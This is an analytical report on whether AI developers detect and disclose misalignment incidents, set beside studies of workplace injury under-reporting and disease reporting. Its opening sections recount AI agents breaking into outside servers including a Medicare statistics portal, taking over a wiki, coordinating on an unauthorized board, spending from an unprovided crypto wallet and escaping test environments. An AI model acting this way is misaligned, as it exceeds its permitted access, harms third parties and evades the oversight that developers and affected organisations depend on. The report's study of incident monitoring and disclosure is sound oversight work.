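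OpenAI explained on September 5 that it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question". Misalignment means that a model acts against its instructions or its developer's intentions. The company reported such findings in research publications and in system cards, the documents that accompany a model's release. It handled the Hugging Face breach as a security incident because the agents had compromised the security of two companies. OpenAI saw the wiki as another example of behavior it had already described in research.

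By this account, people at OpenAI knew what the agents had done on the wiki but did not count it as the sort of event that a company announces. The explanation is plausible for June, because the wiki was nearly abandoned, the harm was small, and OpenAI had published research on similar behavior. The classification was also convenient for OpenAI, because a company can publish a research finding in summary form, whenever it chooses, without having to notify the person who runs the affected website.

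The explanation is less convincing for August. By then OpenAI had learned that agents coordinating through an unauthorized message board could get into another company's servers. Its August 26 account described that board at length, but OpenAI did not disclose the message board on the wiki until the researchers had.

Reuters reviewed the findings of six outside investigators or groups who, after the wiki became public, had identified at least ten more sites between them. Many of the investigators matched text from the wiki to identical text elsewhere. On September 9, Fortune (2026) put the number of additional sites at twelve. OpenAI answered that its own broader review had found nothing else on the scale of Hugging Face. Text matching works only when agents leave text in public view, so it would not have revealed a break-in to a private database.

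### The Medicare portal

Early on June 19, an OpenAI agent working on a task about medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. It retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) draws on almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally by August 12, after reviewing "billions" of past test and training runs. On September 10, it emailed a Services Australia inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public.

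Staff found the message the next afternoon during a daily sweep. News of it took nine days to reach the prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach at the United Nations on September 23.

OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. Throughout those 29 days, it knew about the break-in and whose portal it was. Checking may explain some of that delay, because OpenAI was working through many cases at once. But Services Australia, with less information than OpenAI had, confirmed the weakness in its portal within five days of the email.

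The email went out six days after the wiki report. The tabled documents do not show whether the timing was a coincidence, whether the report made not notifying look riskier, or whether it prompted OpenAI's staff to finish notifications they had already planned.

### What the log review found

The Medicare breach came to light because OpenAI went back through old logs after July. *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity* (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026), a Reuters report of September 25, cites one person briefed on the matter, who estimated that OpenAI had found roughly two dozen incidents of agents behaving in undesirable ways by mid-September. The number kept rising as staff read more logs. OpenAI expected the review to take months and had notified dozens of third parties.

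On the same day, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users on outside websites. By then more than 15 incidents linked to its agents were public, and outside researchers had uncovered many of them. Mills (2026) adds in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* that OpenAI at first saw the Hugging Face incident mainly as a cybersecurity breach and only later as part of a wider pattern. A company investigating a single break-in would have had less reason to search the logs of unrelated training runs.

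A day later, Mills (2026) reported a much larger number in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*. OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes. The count includes failed attempts and some tests in which researchers were trying to provoke misbehavior, and most of the episodes are not known to have caused harm. For example, according to Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5, the model tried to escape a test environment in 1.5 percent of trials where the task was impossible without escaping. At that rate, 200,000 such trials would produce 3,000 episodes.

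Both figures may have been reported honestly. But if the trigger had been set at 30 incidents, OpenAI would have been just below it in mid-September under the narrow definition and far above it under the broad one. A developer allowed to choose the definition could therefore avoid the trigger without hiding any incidents. The broad definition also penalizes testing, because each additional trial designed to provoke misbehavior can raise the count.

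Other developers had also missed incidents. After OpenAI's July announcement, Anthropic reviewed its records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier. A contractor had mistakenly given a test environment internet access. The models took data during one break-in and installed malicious software during another. Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework* that nobody had detected these break-ins at the time. Seetharaman and colleagues note that Google and Meta also reported similar behavior by their agents after the Hugging Face incident prompted them to search for it.

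Freedman and Hadfield argue that the public learned of the summer's incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. That was reasonable in early August, though Hugging Face had itself detected the intruder in its systems, and the wiki researchers soon showed that outsiders could find some incidents on their own. This evidence doesn't establish what share of incidents any developer detects, but it suggests that the share was low at all four developers before July, because each found new cases as soon as it searched for them.

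### A disclosure procedure and 19 cases

OpenAI published a procedure for disclosing misalignment on September 16. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and safety and alignment teams then assign it to one of three tracks. A case ready for disclosure should be public within six business days, and one that needs a minor investigation within twelve (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Cases that need a larger investigation, generally complex ones involving third parties, take longer. Security or legal obligations can delay the details further. An employee who wants to disclose a case and is overruled can appeal to senior leadership.

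OpenAI conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal" (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). Its disclosure procedure is voluntary, so the company can still withhold an incident.

It would have helped most with the wiki, because an employee who saw the posts in June could have flagged them without first showing that they amounted to a security breach. It would have helped less with the Medicare breach, which involved a government agency and would probably have gone onto the slow track. It would not have helped in the weeks before Hugging Face, because a deadline for publishing incidents does not require anyone to look for them.

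OpenAI addressed detection separately. By August 26, it required monitoring of models' written reasoning during all reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) and all tests where the model could use tools. This applied to any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the breach. For the most severe alerts, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. By mid-October, OpenAI said it had extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluation traffic, a large change from the partial coverage that Lemieux and Abouzeid found in earlier training runs.

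The procedure began with six cases, one of which included behavior dating back to October 2025. By October 16, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19. Most had occurred in May or June, and OpenAI did not discover or disclose them until months later, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). The four cases added that week all dated from June, and OpenAI learned of three of them only in August or September. It had apparently known about the fourth for longer, so its disclosure was probably delayed after detection.

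OpenAI rated two of the four cases as critical. In one, an agent downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website without permission. An automated grader scoring the agent's work did not consistently flag the download. The other critical case involved unauthorized changes to internal systems. In a third case, on June 26, a model paid for something with a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers had not given it. OpenAI discovered this in September.

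OpenAI took at least six weeks to publish any of these cases that it found in August, well beyond twelve business days. The procedure allows more time for cases that involve outside parties, as some of these did. But outsiders most need to hear quickly about the incidents that affect them, and a developer can justify almost any delay by saying that it is still investigating.

### What followed disclosure

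The largest consequence was lost training time. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on models intended for release for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. In late September, while its log review was still finding cases, OpenAI announced a pause in training its most capable models. It imposed these measures on itself, and it gave Astra's hacking ability as another reason for the August restrictions. The pauses therefore had more to do with what OpenAI knew than with what it disclosed, since a company that had never read its logs would have had less reason to stop.

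In response to OpenAI's email, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said publicly that he had told Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the way the company disclosed the breach was unacceptable. *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’ for OpenAI* (Kobie, 2026) also describes officials' anger at the delay. The government set up a taskforce and ordered a rapid review, and the breach strengthened its case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

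Much of the anger was about lateness, which gives OpenAI a reason to report the next breach sooner. But the taskforce, the review and the planned law respond at least partly to the break-in itself, so a prompt and courteous report might have led to them too. If OpenAI had sent no email, it might have avoided all of this, at least for a time, but it could not have counted on that. In the same week, Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, reported finding signs of OpenAI's agents on the website of another Australian health agency.

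Freedman and Hadfield, who want independent oversight, wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic deserved credit for their disclosures. Earlier in the summer, OpenAI had described an internal model that behaved so badly that the company took it offline while building new safeguards. The newsletter thezvi praised OpenAI for its candor and for withdrawing the model. Such praise has some value to a company that is recruiting researchers and lobbying governments, but probably much less than a month of training.

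Overall, disclosure did create problems for developers that silence would have postponed. It is harder to say whether silence would have caused them fewer problems in the end, because a serious incident that a developer successfully hid would not appear in any of this coverage. The closest comparison is the wiki case, which went undisclosed for months until outsiders reported it. Other investigators then looked for more sites, and OpenAI promised a disclosure procedure within a day.

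### Avoidance and its rivals

Kai Chen, a research lead on OpenAI's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the company had lacked controls good enough to catch these incidents and that its models had improved faster than it expected. This explanation is simpler than the idea that OpenAI avoided detecting them. It also fits the facts that OpenAI had not extended its monitors to the hacking tests and that responders in June and July did not understand what they were seeing. Rapid improvement in models would also explain why similar behavior appeared at four companies in the same year.

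But incentives can also produce weak controls. OpenAI had a monitor and ran it where it judged the benefit worth the computing power. Nothing published shows whether a wish to avoid bad news influenced that judgment. Neither explanation accounts for the silence about the wiki after June, or for the four weeks between documenting the Medicare breach and emailing the agency, because somebody at OpenAI apparently already knew in both cases.

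For the wiki incident, OpenAI points to the lack of any agreed standard for disclosing misalignment. That is true, and The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the incident does not fit neatly into the reporting categories of the EU code that OpenAI signed. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, in place by May, already had a section on detecting, investigating and externally reporting critical safety incidents. A company also doesn't need an industry standard to tell a website's moderator that its agents are filling the site with text.

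The most direct evidence of avoidance is also the most disputed. Reuters reported that OpenAI's lawyers had discouraged investigators from widening the Hugging Face inquiry to other incidents, which the company denies. Two people familiar with the inquiry described it to Seetharaman and colleagues as locked down, shaped by lawyers and unusually compartmentalized. The sources are anonymous and OpenAI has an interest in denying the report, so neither account deserves much weight alone. Lawyers also have ordinary reasons to keep a breach inquiry narrow and confidential. If the report is accurate, it describes the limited search that the economic models predict.

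OpenAI's next actions are evidence against avoidance. It reviewed billions of runs, extended monitoring to training and tests that it had not been monitoring, and published cases that made it look bad, including some it rated critical. It did this just after tying such findings to pauses and heavier safeguards. If these consequences were enough to make a developer look less, OpenAI would have cut back its search in August. Its account of the misbehaving internal model is stronger evidence, because OpenAI published it before the Hugging Face disclosure and no outsider had forced it to.

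However, the chance of exposure rose along with the cost of finding incidents. Hugging Face had traced an attack to OpenAI's servers, and by September half a dozen groups were searching the web for OpenAI's agents. In the worked example, a developer that prefers not to look for incidents will look for and report them if the chance of outside exposure doubles. A self-interested company under scrutiny and a conscientious one would both have behaved roughly as OpenAI did.

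The same two explanations could apply to the searches at Anthropic, Google and Meta, but these companies may also have searched because OpenAI's disclosure showed them what to look for. OpenAI itself had to retune its monitors with hindsight before they reliably caught this kind of behavior, and a company that had never imagined its test agents breaking into other firms would have had little reason to check. If so, the first disclosure raised detection across the industry mainly by spreading information, and the companies' motives mattered less.

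## Case reports and surveys from workplaces that tied pay or discipline to injuries

The events of 2026 leave it unclear how much AI developers' incentives contributed to their missing incidents. Employers have tied pay and discipline to injury counts for decades, so there is more evidence about how their workers respond. Many use rate-based schemes, which reward workers or managers when few injuries are reported. An injured worker in such a scheme faces a choice like the developer's on a smaller scale, because reporting the injury could get a hazard fixed but leaves the worker worse off.

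### The refinery at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, operators restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped through a vent stack and ignited. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180.

The refinery's bonus plan depended partly on a low injury rate. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), cost measures determined half of the bonus and safety a tenth. In 2003 and 2004, the plan's only safety measure was the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. This rate leaves out deaths. Three people died at the site in 2004, and BP's managers still raised the site's bonuses.

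The refinery's low injury rate reassured people who should have been worried. In July 2004 the refinery reported its best rate ever to BP's head of refining and marketing. Six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager told supervisors that safety performance in 2005 "may be the best ever". BP's refining executives had considered stepping in at Texas City but decided against it because injury rates had improved. According to CBS News, the board also criticized the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces US workplace safety rules, because its focus on sites with high injury rates had drawn attention away from rare catastrophes.

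All of this could happen without anyone hiding an injury, because managers can learn little from even an accurate count of cuts and falls about whether a tower will overflow. Consultants who surveyed the site in late 2004 noted that managers watched individual injuries closely because these counted for or against them while they held the job, whereas a successor might face the consequences of neglected equipment. An AI developer whose safeguards depended on a count of harmful chatbot answers could similarly neglect the security of its model's weights while reporting honest figures.

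The board did not test whether the bonuses also led people to hide injuries, but it did find that staff left other problems unreported. A site plan dated eight days before the explosion listed "not reporting all incidents in fear of consequences" as a risk at the refinery. The vent system had been involved in eight earlier incidents. Three of them appeared in no BP database, and only two led to a safety investigation. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the tower had risen above the range of its gauge in more than three quarters of startups. Operators did not report this, and managers did not review the computer records that showed it.

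These events would not have changed the injury rate unless someone was hurt, so the bonus gave nobody a direct reason to hide them. The board blamed managers who punished mistakes and failed to act on reports.

The best sign that the bonus affected behavior at all comes from a different measure, the share of tasks called for by process safety reviews (which aim to prevent leaks, fires and explosions) that the refinery completed. That share fell from 95 percent in 2002 to 79 percent in 2004. The responsible manager said it had been falling since the measure was dropped from the bonus formula in 2003. This is one manager's explanation, and the refinery was also under pressure to cut costs at the time. If it is right, staff put less effort into safety work once it stopped affecting their pay, which is a different problem from concealing injuries.

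### Five refineries, one company

At the board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker panel, was told not to duplicate the search for the explosion's causes. In 2006 it interviewed more than 700 people and surveyed the workforce at all five of BP's US refineries, which let it compare sites within one company.

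One survey question asked whether management cared more about correcting hazards than about assigning blame after an incident. Another asked whether workers generally didn't bother to report minor incidents and near misses. The table shows how many operators and contractors answered no to the first question and how many answered yes to the second. It also shows how many near misses each refinery reported per major incident, based on annual averages for 2000 to 2005.

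| | Cherry Point | Carson | Whiting | Texas City | Toledo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operators who doubted that fixing hazards came before blame | 7% | 16% | 25% | 46% | 50% |
| Operators who said workers don't bother to report | 18% | 35% | 37% | 47% | 44% |
| Contractors who doubted that fixing hazards came before blame | 8% | 12% | 14% | 15% | 6% |
| Contractors who said workers don't bother to report | 56% | 60% | 60% | 61% | 61% |
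| Near misses per major incident | 1,770 | 36 | 169 | 541 | 48 |

The refineries where operators most distrusted management also had the most doubts about reporting among operators. Injury targets don't explain these differences. Through 2005, the business plans of all five refineries used the same two safety indicators, both based on injuries, yet operators at Toledo were seven times as likely as those at Cherry Point to doubt management's motives. The question about reporting also concerned process-related events such as leaks and small fires, most of which would not have counted toward an injury rate.

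Fear of blame doesn't explain all the missing reports either. At every refinery, most contractors thought that minor incidents went unreported, but few thought management was mainly looking for someone to blame. The panel said reports were also missing because people often failed to recognize hazards and some found the reporting software hard to use. Several small fires broke out at Texas City while BP was investigating the explosion, and employees who regarded fires as a "fact of life" there did not formally report them. The panel did not list bonuses among its reasons.

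BP's anonymous hotline did not make up for the lack of trust. It received two process safety concerns across the US refineries in 2005 and four in the first nine months of 2006. Most of the hourly workers interviewed had never heard of it, and some who knew of it thought BP could identify callers.

The panel used the ratios in the last row of the table to look for missing reports without examining individual cases. Near misses should far outnumber major incidents everywhere, so the low ratios at Carson and Toledo suggested that staff there were failing to notice or report many near misses. Cherry Point's ratio is less reliable than it looks, because the refinery had only one major incident in six years. A second would have reduced the ratio to 885, which is still many times Carson's.

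BP separately recorded "high potential" incidents, whose most serious probable outcome was a major incident, and these counts were a clearer warning sign. Texas City logged five of them in six years and had 14 major incidents. Whiting logged none from 2000 to 2002, when it had ten major incidents. A site should have more close calls than major incidents, so many close calls were probably unrecognized or recorded in a milder category. Texas City's staff reported 1,801 ordinary near misses in 2004 alone, but they rarely identified one as a potential major incident.

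A regulator could make the same comparison for AI developers. If a developer reports several serious incidents and hardly any serious near misses, it is probably overlooking some near misses or classing them as trivial. The regulator wouldn't need access to the developer's logs, but it would need enough serious incidents to calculate a stable ratio.

Texas City had injury bonuses, fear of blame and missing reports at the same time, but neither investigation showed that the bonuses caused the missing reports. The bonuses could have discouraged people from reporting injuries. Establishing this would have required comparing the injury log with medical records, or comparing reporting before and after the bonus plan began.

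### Injuries that never reached the log

Pransky and colleagues (1999), in *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, came closer to measuring the gap between actual and reported injuries. They surveyed and interviewed 110 workers doing similar tasks at three industrial facilities with safety incentives, and also spoke to managers and safety staff. Fewer than 5 percent of the workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year. But more than 85 percent had work-related symptoms, half had persistent problems, and 30 percent had lost time or had their work restricted because of them.

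The gap between 5 and 85 percent overstates the problem, because employers do not necessarily have to record an aching wrist. The 30 percent figure is a better comparison, because US rules generally require employers to record work-related injuries that lead to days away or restricted work. If the workers' accounts are right, at least five out of six such cases went unreported.

Some workers said they didn't report injuries because they feared reprisals or losing their usual job. Others said they thought pain was a normal part of work or aging, or had seen managers ignore earlier reports. Managers wanted to reach a goal of zero reported injuries and misunderstood which injuries they had to record. Pransky and colleagues concluded that the incentives had an indirect but significant negative influence on reporting. They relied on what people told them because they had no comparable facilities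 without incentives. They acknowledged that a clearer answer would require comparing facilities with and without incentives, or data from before and after a scheme began.

The study is better evidence of how large the gap can be than of why it exists. Workers who believe pain is normal would report little of it under any pay plan. Similarly, staff at AI developers can become so used to a behavior that they no longer think of it as an incident. OpenAI gave a similar reason for not disclosing its agents' takeover of the German wiki, saying it regarded the takeover as another example of behavior it had already described in research.

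### How common the schemes are

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, later ran a nationally representative survey of US manufacturers with more than ten employees. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) estimates that 22 percent had rate-based schemes in 2010 and 14 percent had behavior-based ones, which reward workers for things such as suggesting safety improvements or wearing protective gear. Policies that penalized workers were much more common. About 69 percent of manufacturers disciplined workers for unsafe practices, and 56 percent tested workers for drugs or alcohol after an incident.

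GAO found only two studies of whether incentive schemes affect injury reporting, both based on workers' perceptions. Neither found a relationship. Only Brown and colleagues (2005) examined rate-based schemes, asking nurses in two states how often injuries were reported where they worked. Lauver and Lester (2007) examined behavior-based schemes, which give workers no obvious reason to hide injuries.

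GAO also interviewed more than 50 experts and officials, several of whom thought that rate-based schemes could discourage reporting. They expected concealment to be most common where injuries were minor or easy to hide and rewards were large. They also warned that when one reported injury loses the whole team its reward, workers have a reason to press each other not to report. These opinions are informed and fit the economic models, but some of the people interviewed came from unions or employer associations with a stake in the answer.

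GAO's survey also suggests that pressure from clients can lead companies to tie rewards to injury rates. About a third of manufacturers that make goods under contract had clients that asked for their injury rates before signing. Of these, 38 percent had rate-based schemes, compared with 13 percent of those whose clients did not ask. Larger manufacturers were more likely to have such schemes and may also have had more demanding clients, so the clients' questions may not have caused the difference. Still, a company that could lose a contract over its injury rate has a motive to reward staff for keeping the rate low.

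### What the carpenters reported

In *Safety, Incentives, and the Reporting of Work-Related Injuries Among Union Carpenters*, Lipscomb, Nolan and colleagues (2013) surveyed 1,020 apprentices at three union training programs in and around Chicago, southern Illinois and St. Louis. The survey was anonymous, and 85 percent of those approached took part. Of the respondents, 46 percent said that injuries on their current site were reported always or most of the time, while more than 30 percent said they were rarely or almost never reported.

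Lipscomb and colleagues then compared sites with different policies. The table shows how many workers at sites with and without each policy said that injuries were usually reported. A ratio below 1 means that reporting was less common at sites with the policy.

| Policy on the current site | Workers under it | Usually reported, with policy | Usually reported, without | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
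|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discipline or threats for being injured | 70 | 24% | 48% | 0.51 (0.34–0.78) |
| Discipline for failing to report an injury | 165 | 48% | 46% | 1.04 (0.87–1.24) |
| Rewards for individuals without injuries | 138 | 56% | 45% | 1.23 (1.04–1.46) |
| Rewards for groups with few reports | 84 | 57% | 46% | 1.26 (1.03–1.53) |
| Rewards for supervisors with few reports | 58 | 47% | 47% | 1.00 (0.75–1.33) |

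Workers were about half as likely to report injuries where they faced discipline for being injured. This result is based on only 70 workers, but even the top of the ratio's confidence interval is well below 1. Under such policies, 30 percent of workers felt that they could report an injury without worrying about their jobs, compared with 66 percent of other workers.

Lipscomb and colleagues found no sign that rewards suppressed reports. Reporting was slightly more common where individuals or groups could win prizes, and rewards for supervisors made no difference. The researchers did not conclude that prizes encourage reporting, and they cautioned that the lack of a clear link doesn't show that the programs had no effect. They thought the effect probably varied with how managers behaved.

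The row on failing to report is relevant to the concealment penalty discussed above. Many employers threaten to punish workers who hide injuries, but on these sites the threat made no measurable difference, possibly because workers received conflicting messages. Lipscomb and colleagues point out that a safety officer may want every injury reported while a foreman still wants to fire whoever got hurt. A regulator's penalty for concealment could have little effect for the same reason if employees of an AI company think their own managers would rather not know about incidents.

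The apprentices' written comments mostly described fear of losing work. Several expected that if they reported an injury, they would be laid off weeks or months later on some other pretext. A few mentioned prizes. One thought prizes made people try harder to be safe, while another described the message to crews as "Don't report it and we'll get a bonus at 100 days". One apprentice had worked for a company that needed a record of zero accidents to keep a major contract, and understood that anyone who got hurt would lose their job.

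Some injuries were treated but not recorded. Of the apprentices surveyed, 15 percent knew of coworkers who had used private health insurance for a work injury instead of workers' compensation, the insurance that employers carry for such injuries. When asked why, 64 percent of this group said that employers looked unfavorably on workers who filed claims, and 37 percent mentioned discipline or lost prizes. AI incidents can also be fixed without being counted, for example when an engineer patches a fault as an ordinary bug.

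In a 2015 study, Lipscomb and two other colleagues surveyed union carpenters in Washington State. Most felt able to report injuries without fear, but many thought it best not to report minor ones. Fear and non-reporting were more common where workers thought management handled accidents unfairly. Workers' expectations of how managers would treat them seemed to matter more than the formal scheme, as at BP's refineries.

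### What these surveys cannot establish

The carpenters estimated how often injuries on their site were reported. They may not have known the true rate, especially on large sites or where people hid injuries from each other. A worker who distrusts the foreman may also be more likely to assume both that injured colleagues face discipline and that they don't report their injuries. The two answers would then be correlated even if the actual reporting rate were the same on every site.

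The survey also took place at a single point in time, so its results would look the same whether discipline made workers hide injuries or harsh managers both imposed discipline and frightened workers in other ways. In the second case, abolishing the formal policy would change little. The survey may also have missed the people most affected, because workers who lost their jobs after reporting an injury and left the trade would no longer have been in the classroom.

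A similar problem could hide a drop in reporting caused by prizes. Suppose large contractors have better safety staff, so workers there report 65 percent of injuries without prizes and 55 percent with them. Small contractors never offer prizes, and their workers report 40 percent. If four fifths of the workers without prizes are at small contractors, the average without prizes is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 65 = 45 percent. The survey would then find that workers reported 55 percent of injuries with prizes and 45 percent without, close to what the carpenters described, even though prizes had reduced reporting everywhere they were used.

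These figures are invented, but the assumption behind them is plausible. In GAO's survey, 45 percent of large manufacturers had rate-based schemes, compared with about 13 percent of small ones. Lipscomb and colleagues found that their results did not change after adjusting for the training program, time in the trade and time with the employer, but they did not adjust for the size of the contractor or the quality of its management.

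Better evidence would come from comparing actual injuries with recorded ones. OSHA's inspectors tried this from 2009 by checking employers' injury logs against medical records and interviews. Of the 264 sites they had inspected by October 2011, almost half had errors that would have affected the injury rate. But the sites were not a nationally representative sample, and most of the errors were minor, such as a wrong number of days off work. The audits therefore couldn't show whether incentive schemes caused the errors.

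One building project suggests that rewards for few injuries can coexist with honest reporting. Lipscomb and colleagues cite research by McDonald and colleagues (2009) on a large university site in Colorado where workers and supervisors earned rewards for low injury counts. The project also penalized failure to report, trained workers extensively and removed hazards where it could. It recorded many minor injuries and few serious ones, the opposite of what one would expect if workers were hiding whatever injuries they could. Because the project combined these measures, its results don't show which of them kept reporting high.

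### A lost bonus or a punishment

Among the carpenters, discipline was linked to less reporting, but prizes were not. Heavy safeguards in an if-then commitment are more like discipline in the size of the loss they impose. A carpenter gains little by hiding an injury to protect a free lunch, but may gain months of wages by hiding one to keep a job. Pausing a leading model for a month is closer to losing a job, while lighter safeguards, such as reading more logs or adding a filter, are closer to losing a prize. The carpenters' results on prizes are therefore weak evidence about the effects of triggers that would halt a major product.

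An if-then commitment is structured more like a bonus rule, because it sets out the consequences in advance without assigning blame. Much of what the carpenters feared was unwritten and depended on a foreman's mood. But a developer that reports an incident can also face consequences that no rule sets out, as OpenAI did when its disclosure of the Medicare breach angered the Australian government. Fixing the safeguards in advance removes only some of the uncertainty. Aviation programs try to remove more by protecting people who report their own errors.

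With a bonus at 100 days without an injury, a crew loses almost nothing from an injury on day 2, since it can start counting again, but nearly the whole bonus from one on day 99. Similarly, if safeguards trigger at 30 incidents, the 29th report changes nothing by itself, the 30th brings the full safeguards, and later ones may add little. The temptation to reclassify or postpone a report should therefore be greatest just below the threshold. Tightening safeguards in several small steps would reduce the burden that any single report could add. It would also give developers more thresholds to avoid, though they would gain less by avoiding each one.

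Workers are an imperfect comparison for AI companies, partly because an injured carpenter knows about the injury without having to look for it. These surveys therefore mainly cover whether workers disclose injuries and provide little evidence about how hard people look for problems. Texas City's unread records of tower levels are a closer parallel to an AI company's unread logs.

An injured carpenter also feels the pain, and may need the medical care and wages that a formal claim would bring. A developer whose AI model harms a user does not suffer the injury and gets no compensation for reporting it, so in this respect it has less reason to report than a worker does. But a company can usually survive a costly report, while a worker who loses a job may not be able to pay the rent.

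People within a company also have their own incentives. After the explosion, BP dismissed three hourly workers and three low-level supervisors. By the end of 2006, the Baker panel knew of no other dismissals or discipline in the refinery's management, although BP had put the plant manager on paid leave. The group chief executive's bonus for 2005 was 40 percent lower than the year before. An if-then commitment places a burden on the whole company, but managers decide how that burden reaches employees. If an AI company linked pay to launch dates, an engineer who reported the 30th incident could cost the whole team its bonus, and the team would have the same reason as a construction crew to discourage the report.

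### What US regulators allow

OSHA uses employers' injury records to help decide which workplaces to inspect, so schemes that discourage reporting can mislead it. Until 2016, OSHA had no regulation aimed at these schemes. A worker who lost a bonus for reporting an injury could file a retaliation complaint, but only within 30 days, and the complaint would address only that worker's loss.

OSHA first restricted the schemes in June 2011, when it prohibited participants in its Voluntary Protection Programs from rewarding workers for low injury rates. These programs exempt exemplary workplaces from routine inspections. One regional office told GAO that almost 20 percent of its participants had schemes that broke the new policy. OSHA itself still rewarded companies for low injury rates, since participants had to keep theirs below their industry's average in at least one of the last three years.

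In March 2012, OSHA told its regional and whistleblower officials that programs that discouraged reporting could violate laws against retaliation and its own record-keeping rules. The following month, GAO recommended that OSHA put guidance on incentive schemes into its inspectors' manual and apply the 2011 restriction to its other cooperative programs, and OSHA agreed.

A May 2016 regulation went further by requiring employers to have a reasonable procedure for reporting injuries that would not discourage a reasonable employee from reporting accurately, and by prohibiting retaliation against employees who reported. OSHA could now cite an employer without waiting for a worker to complain. OSHA explained that employers could not deny a worker a benefit for reporting an injury, which put many rate-based schemes in doubt. Employers could still withhold a reward from someone who had broken a safety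 rule.

OSHA softened this position in an October 2018 memorandum without changing the regulation's text. The memorandum permits rate-based schemes as long as they do not discourage reporting. An employer may even withhold a prize or bonus because of a reported injury if it has taken adequate precautions to ensure that employees feel free to report. Simply telling employees that they won't face retaliation may not be enough, particularly if they stand to lose a large bonus.

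The 2016 regulation remains in force, as interpreted in the 2018 memorandum. Employers may not retaliate against employees for reporting injuries, but they may use a rate-based scheme if they take adequate precautions. OSHA's examples of precautions are rewards for identifying unsafe conditions, training on the right to report, and a way to evaluate whether employees are willing to report.

Measuring staff's willingness to report incidents would be useful at AI developers too. If safeguards depended on incident reports, a regulator could have an outside body confidentially survey a developer's staff about unreported incidents. The Baker panel used a similar survey and found large differences in trust between BP refineries, which the company had been judging by their injury rates.

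## Natural experiments in which the consequences of reporting changed

The carpenters' survey could not separate the effect of a policy from the effect of the kind of employer that adopts one. Researchers can do this better when the consequences of reporting change on a known date for a reason outside their control, such as a new law. They can then compare reports before and after the change, preferably alongside a group that it did not affect. Economists call this a natural experiment. Two studies of disease outbreaks are of this kind. In the studies of air pollution, the penalty stayed the same and the opportunity to avoid it varied. The hospital study has no change over time and instead compares hospitals that look for a problem more often with hospitals that look less often.

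### Meningitis and the Hajj

In 1987 bacterial meningitis broke out during the Hajj pilgrimage, and in 1988 Saudi Arabia responded by requiring all pilgrims to be vaccinated. The vaccine cost $55, more than many travelers from the worst-affected countries could afford. Enforcement was loose, and Saudi officials reportedly concentrated on travelers from countries known to have the disease. A government that reported cases could therefore expect its pilgrims to face stricter enforcement.

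In 1996, after a large epidemic in sub-Saharan Africa, the World Health Organization (WHO) and its partners began supplying subsidized vaccine. To get it, a country had to show that weekly cases in the affected districts had crossed an epidemic threshold. This rule worked like a harm-based trigger, except that crossing the threshold brought help.

Laxminarayan and colleagues used the two changes to test whether countries report less when reporting harms them and more when it benefits them. They recorded whether each of 54 African countries reported any meningitis cases in a given year. Their main analysis covers 1980 to 2002. They used earlier data, starting in 1966, only to sort countries by how much meningitis they had reported.

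A country scores +1 in a year when it starts reporting cases, −1 when it stops and 0 when nothing changes. If three countries stop and one starts, the average score is −2/54, or −3.7 percent. The regression then explains each country's score in each year:

yearly change = country constant + a × (1989–1995) + b × (1997–2002) + error

The terms in brackets equal 1 in those years and 0 otherwise. *a* measures how much faster countries stopped reporting under the Hajj requirement than before 1988, and *b* measures how much faster they started reporting under the vaccine program than before 1988. The country constant, or fixed effect, accounts for whatever about a country stays the same throughout. Laxminarayan and colleagues left out 1988 and 1996 because the rules changed partway through those years. They also ran the regression on measles, which neither policy concerned, to detect general changes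 in how countries reported disease.

The table gives the estimates in percentage points per year, with standard errors in brackets.

| | Countries | Hajj requirement | Vaccine program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meningitis | 54 | −5.0 (1.7) | +6.2 (1.8) |
| Measles | 54 | −1.6 (1.3) | −0.4 (1.0) |
| Meningitis relative to measles | 54 | −3.4 (2.1) | +6.6 (2.0) |
| Meningitis, countries more than 1% Muslim | 48 | −5.4 (1.7) | +5.3 (1.9) |
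| Meningitis, other countries | 6 | −2.4 (5.9) | +13.5 (5.0) |

Before 1988 the share of countries reporting meningitis was roughly flat. The estimates imply that about 19 fewer countries reported cases in 1995 than in 1988, and about 20 more in 2002 than in 1996. These are large movements among 54 countries. (The article's text gives a p-value of 0.02 for both main estimates, while its table marks them as below 0.01.)

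The drop is less certain when measles is the comparison, because the estimate is only about 1.6 standard errors from zero. The comparison by religion adds little evidence. The requirement should have mattered less to countries that send few pilgrims, and the estimate for them is smaller, but it is based on only six countries and is compatible with no effect or a very large one.

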